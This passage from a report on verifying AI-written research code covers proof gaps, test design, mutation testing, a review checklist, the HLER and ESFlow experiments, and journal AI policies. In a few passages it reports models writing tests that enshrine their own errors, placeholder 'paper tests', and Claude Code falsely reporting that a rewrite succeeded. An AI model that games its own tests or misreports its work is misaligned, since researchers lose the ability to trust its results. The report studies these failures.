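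A proof also doesn't cover the software around the proved part. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a compression program that had been proved correct with Lean, a proof checker and programming language. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. Gunton reviews the verification of parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, and reports gaps discovered only after its developers announced the work.

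Code can be called "verified" even when little has been proved about its output. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier method in which a model writes code in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and then translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 164 short exercises ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs made no general statement about what the output should be, so Dafny had little to prove beyond basics such as whether the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9% tied the output to a separately defined requirement. These results are a reason to distrust the word "verified" but not the earlier method, which wasn't designed to produce such statements.

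Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. They work for a company that sells verification, but their argument applies well to research. Fully specifying an analysis would mean stating which patients to include, how to treat missing answers and which statistical model to fit. Most silent errors arise in these decisions, and a proof checker can't test whether they suit the study. Proofs are better suited to the reusable parts of research software, such as a sorting routine or an equation solver, where people can agree on the right output.

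### When the model writes its own tests

Wrong code can pass a test if the same misunderstanding produced both. Suppose a researcher asks for the percentage change from a baseline of 80 to a final value of 100. The answer is 25%, but a model that divides by the final value instead of the baseline gets 20%, and may write a test that expects 20%. A model can also obtain the expected value by running the code and copying the output. That test would show only that the code's output hasn't changed since.

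Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which many patches that passed automatically generated tests failed hidden ones. Proofs don't remove the problem if a model also writes the specification. Vempaty and colleagues tested their own system, in which separate agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, write the specification, the code and the proof. Every finished program had a checked proof and passed the examples in the problem description, but 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set of exercises and 14.8% did on a harder set.

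A wrong or incomplete specification is the most likely cause, although a fault in the hidden tests or in the translation between languages would produce the same result. On the harder set, only 7.8% of all attempts produced a program that had a proof and passed the hidden tests.

*VERINA (2025)*, a benchmark for this kind of work, gives an example of a faulty specification. A model had to state which values of a number k the program should accept. It required k to be less than the number of distinct items in a list, but k could also equal that number. A proof based on that specification would not cover the case where the two are equal. The same kind of error left 184 eyes out of the eye study at Moorfields.

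The expected values in a test should therefore come from somewhere other than the code, such as a hand calculation, a worked textbook example, or a person who has read the method but not the program. Asking a fresh session of the same model to write the tests from the description is a weaker substitute. It avoids copying from the code, but the model may misread the description the same way twice.

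### Measuring tests with planted bugs

A researcher can find out how strong a set of tests is by deliberately breaking the code. This is called mutation testing. A tool or a person makes one small change at a time, such as replacing "<=" with "<", and runs the tests after each. If they still pass, they would have missed that bug. Take a function that averages pain scores from 0 to 10 and ignores the missing-value code 999:

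```
def mean_pain(scores):
    valid = [s for s in scores if s <= 10]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

The first test below checks that the scores 4 and 6 average 5. The second checks that 4, 10 and 999 average 7.

| Planted bug | Caught by the first test | Caught by the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only scores below 10 | No | Yes |
| Keep every score, including 999 | No | Yes |
| Divide by the number of all scores | No | Yes |
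| Return the highest valid score | Yes | Yes |

Both tests run every line of the function, so a tool that measures only how much code the tests run would rate them equally. But the first catches one of the four planted bugs and the second catches all four. Neither would reveal that this data set also uses −9 for patients who refused to answer, and that the function treats −9 as a pain score. Planted bugs are changes to existing code, so they can't show that the code lacks a rule it needs.

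Planted bugs, or mutants, are a useful but imperfect substitute for real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults in five Java programs. For 73% of them, tests that exposed the real fault also caught planted bugs that the other tests had missed. The exceptions included faults where the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. In research code, using a z-test instead of a t-test would be an error of that kind, so tests that catch most planted bugs are better evidence that the details of the code are correct than that the method is.

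The same technique can be used to test tools that search code for errors. Samsonau built scicode-lint, which looks for 66 kinds of methodological and technical error in scientific Python, including data leakage and unset random seeds. It checks code using questions that larger models wrote in advance. A small model on the user's own computer applies them to each file, which takes one to two and a half minutes. Samsonau tested the tool on 50 short programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which contained 148 planted bugs. He also ran it on data science notebooks in which people had labelled the leakage errors, and on code from published papers.

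Precision is the share of a tool's warnings that are correct.

| Code examined | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generated programs with planted bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 85% |
| Notebooks, leakage while preparing the data | People | 65% | 100% |
| Notebooks, repeated use of the test data | People | 80% | 18% |
| 38 papers, also used to improve the tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | Unknown |
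| 35 other papers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | Unknown |

Testing on planted bugs overstated the tool's recall. The tool found 85% of them, but in the notebooks it missed most cases of repeated use of the test data and every case where the same records appeared in both the training and the test data. On the 35 papers it had never seen, nearly half of its warnings were wrong or doubtful.

The tool was least precise on the warnings it rated critical, where a correct warning would matter most. Only five of the 21 critical warnings in the first group of papers (24%) were valid, in a category that includes data leakage, so a researcher would have to investigate about four to find one real error.

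## What should a researcher check before relying on generated analysis code?

A researcher should check that the code follows a plan written beforehand, that the lines defining the sample, the outcome and the statistical model are right, and that the whole program recovers a known answer. A program can run without an error message and still give a wrong result. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 statistical tasks in Stata, R and Python. Models that could only write a script succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 97% for agents that could also run and revise it. The agents removed almost all the failures that a user would notice but only about half of the silent errors, so most of the remaining errors were silent.

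### Seven steps, in the order of a project

1. Write down the data rules and the planned analysis before asking for code. The rules should cover who belongs in the sample, what codes such as 999 mean and how to treat repeated records. The evidence for this step is fairly good. Stoisser and colleagues' agents chose the wrong column much less often when they could ask about an ambiguous request. In the Moorfields eye study, a detailed plan mostly stopped the agent from losing 184 eyes, but the agent ignored another instruction in the same plan.

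2. Have the model write one small piece at a time, and check each piece before going on. This is mainly expert judgement. Wasser, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating LLMs in Open Source*, recommend small, well-defined tasks because people can review the results more easily. On the other hand, Cui and Alexander's models failed more often when they wrote an analysis in five stages, though those models could not run their code and nobody corrected one stage before the next.

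3. Keep the estimation in established libraries. A model should call R's survival package, for example, and not write its own survival analysis. Two experiments described below, on systems called HLER and ESFlow, support this step.

4. Record the data version, code version, software environment and random seed behind every result. ZBW's *The README File* (2026), which draws on advice from the American Economic Association's data editor, recommends starting this record at the very beginning of a project, because reconstructing it later is slow. That advice is expert judgement, but there is evidence that the environment matters. Hu and colleagues saw some programs pass in one software environment and fail in another.

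5. Check the program against known answers, such as simulated data or a hand calculation. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, advise writing these tests before the code. They also warn of "paper tests", which pass because the model has supplied placeholder data or a dummy function. Experiments with planted bugs show that good tests catch many errors in ordinary software, but there is less evidence for analysis code.

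6. Read the decisive lines, meaning those that define the sample, the outcome and the estimator. The evidence is indirect. Most of the silent errors that Yan and colleagues classified arose in selecting or transforming the data, so these lines are a sensible place to look. No experiment has compared reading them with reading the whole program.

7. Have someone else rerun everything from the raw data on another computer. This exposes missing files and steps that someone did by hand. It doesn't show that the analysis is right, because, as Brodeur and colleagues warn, a faulty program can regenerate its own wrong result perfectly. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish rerunning the original code from rewriting the analysis using only the paper's description. Rewriting takes longer but can reveal errors that a rerun would repeat.

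Agents that run commands or handle confidential data need security precautions as well, such as read-only access to the original files.

### One day for a 2,000-line pipeline

Suppose a hospital team wants to know whether a drug reduces readmissions. An agent has written a 2,000-line pipeline that produces an odds ratio, and the researcher has eight hours to check it.

There isn't enough time to read all 2,000 lines of the program. At the speeds IBM used for inspections, each reader would need about 29 hours. Even at 200 lines an hour, reading would take ten hours and leave no time to run any tests.

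The researcher can find the decisive lines by working backwards. The odds ratio comes from a line that fits a model, and each variable in that model comes from earlier lines. Every join, filter, replacement of missing values and change of units along the way belongs on the list. In this invented example, the pipeline might divide up as follows:

| Part of the pipeline | Lines | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
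| Joins and filters that define the sample | 90 | Read every line |
| Definitions of the treatment and the outcome | 60 | Read every line |
| Missing values and units | 80 | Read every line |
| Main statistical model | 20 | Read every line |
| Loading files and renaming columns | 450 | Row counts, ranges and simulated data |
| Additional analyses | 400 | Compare their settings with the main model's |
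| Tables and figures | 700 | Compare the main numbers with the saved results |
| Logs and file handling | 200 | Search for error handlers |

That leaves 250 lines to read. The plan calls for each patient's first admission at age 65 or over, treats death within 30 days as a separate outcome, and adjusts for age and kidney function. Three of the 250 lines are:

```
cohort = admissions[admissions["age"] > 65].copy()
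cohort["readmitted"] = (cohort["days_to_next"] <= 30).astype(int)
result = smf.logit("readmitted ~ drug + age", data=cohort).fit()
```

All three lines run, and none looks odd unless the reader compares it with the plan. The first line drops patients who are exactly 65 and keeps every admission instead of only each patient's first. The third line leaves out kidney function.

The second line contains the most dangerous mistake. A patient who died has no next admission, so "days_to_next" is blank. Because pandas treats the comparison with a blank as false, the program counts that patient as not readmitted, which could make a drug that killed people appear to prevent readmissions.

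If the plan already exists, the day could go like this:

| Hours | Task | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trace the odds ratio back and mark the decisive lines | A number from the wrong table or run |
| 2 | Read the 250 lines against the plan, with a break | Wrong rules for the sample, outcome or model |
| 1.5 | Check row counts after each step, and follow ten patients from the raw records to the final table | Lost, duplicated or misclassified patients |
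| 1.5 | Run the whole pipeline on simulated data with a known effect | Errors in the unread lines that change the estimate |
| 1 | Refit the main model in another statistics package | Wrong settings in the model |
| 1 | Have a colleague rerun everything on a clean machine | Missing files and undocumented steps |

The ten patients should include awkward cases, such as someone aged exactly 65, someone with two admissions and someone who died. Choosing at random works well only for finding common errors. In the Moorfields study, the agent lost about 3% of the eyes, and ten random eyes would have included one of them only about 27% of the time. Checking a single eye exactly at the cut-off would have revealed the mistake.

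An AI reviewer can read the other 1,750 lines in the meantime, though it will miss some errors and raise false alarms. If the 250 lines contain several mistakes, the rest of the program probably has more, and one day won't be enough. Nobody has tested this timetable, which is based on a judgement about where errors are most likely and which of them would matter.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

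A researcher doesn't need to spend a day checking the code for a plot they will look at once and delete. Edmunds, in *Responsible use of AI in research software*, describes developers who reserve vibe coding and less reliable code for personal or low-stakes projects. Bridgeford and colleagues likewise wrote their rules for software that people will use more than once. At the other extreme, pharmaverse (2026), a community that develops R packages for clinical research, begins its draft guidance with patient safety, because its software can contribute to the evidence on whether a treatment is safe.

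| Use of the result | Reasonable minimum | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory plot for the researcher alone | Row counts, ranges and one value worked out by hand | Minutes |
| Choice of the next experiment | The same, plus the decisive lines and a record of the run | A few hours |
| Published finding | All seven steps | A day or more |
| Claim that could change patients' treatment | All seven steps, a second program written from the plan, and review by a statistician and a clinician | Days or weeks |

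These times are also judgements. The category can change even if nobody edits the code, for instance when a colleague puts an exploratory plot into a grant application. The researcher should then complete the checks for the new category before the application is submitted.

### HLER: fixed code and three human decisions

HLER is a system for social science research that divides the work between a language model, fixed code and a person. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes questions, criticises methods and writes the paper. Fixed R code builds the data set and calculates the estimates. The person chooses the research question, decides whether the method can support a causal claim, and decides whether to publish. They make the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates, so they can't pick the method that gives the result they like best.

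In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (June 2026), Zhu, Wang and Zhang compared HLER with an unrestricted version that used the same model and the same instructions for shared reasoning tasks. In the unrestricted version, the model also wrote the data and estimation code, and the system moved from stage to stage without anyone's approval. They ran each version 100 times, 25 times on each of four data sets. Three experts graded every run by majority vote.

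| Share of runs | HLER | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The method could support a causal claim | 65% | 31% |
| The results, text and references agreed | 78% | 29% |
| Critical failure | 16% | 72% |

Thirty-five HLER runs failed on the causal method alone, but only 16 runs counted as critical failures because Zhu and colleagues didn't count runs in which the person noticed a flaw and refused to publish. In one such run, the model estimated the effect of rural health insurance on inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. The comparison was unsound because the two groups had already been diverging before the insurance began. The model's early drafts understated this problem, but the person withheld the study.

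Counting refusals as successes makes sense for measuring how many unreliable claims get out, but it doesn't show how often HLER produces a usable study. If every run with a defect counted as a failure, HLER's failure rate would be at least 35%, and up to 74% if no run had more than one kind of defect. Defects usually occur together, as they did in the unrestricted version, so the rate is probably nearer 35%, which would still be about half the unrestricted version's rate.

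The unrestricted version also had no way to withhold a study. One person reading its finished papers and rejecting the bad ones might have prevented many of the same failures, with less work than making three decisions per study. The experts weren't told which version they were grading, but only an HLER run could end in a refusal, so they must have been able to identify the version from some records.

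The experiment is weak evidence about coding errors. The experts named a data or programming mistake as the main problem in only one failed run from each version, even though the unrestricted model wrote its own code. The larger differences were in invented references and facts (21 runs against 3), text that contradicted the results (18 against 3), questions the data could not answer (17 against 4) and weak causal methods (15 against 5). The experts assigned only one main cause to each failed run, and they may also have missed silent errors.

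Zhu and colleagues then turned the human decisions and the fixed code on and off separately, with 20 runs for each combination. These are the rates of critical failure:

| | Person approves | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Model writes the code | 45% | 70% |

The right-hand column is the best evidence for fixed code, because nobody could withhold a study in either of those conditions. Failures fell from 14 runs to 7, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). With fixed code, human decisions reduced failures from 7 runs to 4, but this benefit is harder to interpret because the person may have withheld some studies rather than improved them.

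The gap between HLER and the unrestricted version was widest (16% against 88%) for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which appear in very few publications. This fits the idea that oversight matters most on unfamiliar data, but 25 runs per version is weak evidence.

The paper also has a formula for dividing a supervisor's attention between specific approval points and general oversight:

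share spent on approval points = ln(c × n × a / g) / a

Here n is the number of candidate outputs the model produces, c describes how alike they are in quality, and a and g measure how productive approval points and general oversight are. With c = 2, n = 5 and a = g = 3, the best share is ln(10) / 3, or about 77%. If c × n × a is no larger than g, the best share is zero and approval points aren't worth having. But the experiment didn't measure any of these quantities, so a researcher can't use the formula to decide how to divide a real day.

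A run cost $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees and took 20 to 25 minutes. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on their decisions, and that time could well be the larger expense.

### ESFlow: combining modules that experts have checked

ESFlow restricts the language model further, allowing it only to choose tools, set their options and connect them. The 24 tools analyse the land and rivers in a climate model. One matches river gauges to grid cells, for example, and another draws maps. A typical 15-line workflow runs hundreds or thousands of lines of code that experts maintain. Before running a workflow, ESFlow checks that the tools exist and fit together.

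Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, gave six models seven tasks, four times each, both with ESFlow and when free to write their own Python. If a program crashed, the model received the error message and could try to repair it up to three times. A run succeeded only if its numbers matched a reference analysis exactly.

| Result of 168 runs | ESFlow, first attempt | ESFlow, after repairs | Own Python, first attempt | Own Python, after repairs |
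|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent error | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Obviously wrong output | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

Of the 61 Python programs that stopped crashing after repairs, 39 had a silent error and only six gave the right answer. An error message shows why a program stopped, but not whether it weights the grid cells correctly. Researchers should therefore be wary of a script that runs only after several rounds of repair.

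Different models also made the same mistakes. In one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow by month before looking for extremes, which smooths out the extremes. Asking a second model would probably have given false reassurance.

The 5% success rate for free Python is almost certainly too low. In one silent error, GPT-5 counted coastal grid cells as entirely land, which changed the averages by only 1–2%. In the journal's public discussion of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, an anonymous referee asked whether some "silent errors" might be rounding differences or equally valid methods, and whether the free-Python models could call the same tools. If they couldn't, the experiment can't separate the benefit of having good tools from the benefit of restricting models to them.

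The referee also asked how anyone had validated the tools. If the reference analysis used the same tools as ESFlow, both could contain the same error and their results would still match perfectly. The models are also old now and, unlike current coding agents, couldn't explore the data or test their code.

A model can still give good tools the wrong instructions. All eight of ESFlow's silent errors came from one small model, o4-mini, including four in which it read "1985–1989" as two years instead of five. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in all 28 first attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 27.

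This reliability makes ESFlow less flexible. It can't analyse the ocean or the atmosphere until someone adds tools for them, and its workflows don't support conditional steps, such as using a different method if too many measurements are missing. A library of existing methods is also little help to a researcher inventing a new one. When a request needs a tool that doesn't exist, some models produce a workflow from the available tools anyway. The tools also need maintenance, because a change in the climate model's output could make them give wrong results without warning.

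As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that when an analysis needs something new, a model can draft one small function, which an expert can then test and add to the library. This suits a laboratory that runs similar analyses every month. For a single unusual study, the checking may take more time than it saves.

### What the published guidance asks for

Bridgeford and colleagues give scientists ten rules for coding with AI. The first five are to learn about the problem and the data, separate framing the problem from coding it, choose a suitable kind of tool, think through a solution, and give the model the right information. The other five are to write tests first, use AI to find gaps in the tests, watch the model's progress, read its code critically, and improve the code in small steps.

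In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, Russell Poldrack, one of the researchers behind the rules, describes using Claude Code on a problem beyond his own knowledge. He had it rewrite a brain-imaging tool to use his Mac's graphics processor. Claude Code reported success, but the new program didn't use the processor and was much slower than the original. It took several hours to discover that the algorithm couldn't work on that hardware.

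The rules come from their authors' experience. A similar set for environmental science came from a literature review and months of writing by 22 people, according to UC Santa Barbara. Neither set came from an experiment.

Organisations that review research software have moved from advice to requirements on AI use. Wasser and colleagues set out the policy of pyOpenSci, which reviews Python packages, and *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026) sets out that of rOpenSci, which mainly reviews R packages. In March, rOpenSci (2026) added a compulsory item about AI to all its submission forms. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) requires a section on AI use in every paper, and incomplete disclosure can lead to rejection or a report to the author's institution.

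Ordinary journals vary more. OBHDP, a journal of organisational behaviour, has *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing*. The February 2026 version of the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* doesn't mention generative AI, whereas another economics journal's *Data and AI policies* explicitly covers AI-generated software code.

| Organisation | Where authors disclose AI use | What people must do |
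|---|---|---|
| pyOpenSci | README file and the top of each affected module | Review, edit, test and understand the code |
| rOpenSci | Submission form | Review all generated material carefully |
| JOSS | A section of the paper, naming tools and versions | Check everything and make the main design decisions |
| OBHDP | Submission form, and also the paper if AI is part of the method | Take full responsibility |
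| American Economic Association | No separate requirement | Supply code and instructions that regenerate the results |

pyOpenSci and rOpenSci want LLM use disclosed so that reviewers know which code to examine closely. At OBHDP, only the editors see the disclosure form during review, and the journal treats help with debugging as minor enough to leave out of the paper. But a model that debugs an analysis can change its result, as happened with ESFlow's repaired programs.

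The American Economic Association's data editor checks that the submitted files work and reproduce the results. Authors must supply all the code that turns raw data into the final data set, even if the data are confidential. This means more errors can be found, whoever wrote the code.

All the policies that address AI hold people responsible for what they submit, but they differ on how much those people must understand. pyOpenSci expects authors to understand their code and be able to maintain it. For new algorithms, it advises them to learn from the model and then write their own version, partly because the model may copy licensed code without credit. rOpenSci gives the example of authors who aren't proficient in C and had a model write most of their C code. It would direct reviewers to the tests of the C code, though it's unclear how such authors could carefully review that code.

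JOSS now also requires projects developed in private to have at least six months of public history before submission. Smith (2026), in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future*, explains that work that once took three months may now take three days, so the amount of code is no longer a good sign of effort. rOpenSci decided against such a requirement because its authors often want feedback on early work. JOSS doesn't accept single-use code, so most analysis scripts will never go through its review.

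No published study seems to have tested whether any of these rules or policies reduces errors. rOpenSci planned trials during 2026 to see where AI could help in its reviews, but those wouldn't show whether disclosure works. The Microsoft experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, because telling engineers that an author had used AI made no detectable difference to how they rated the code.
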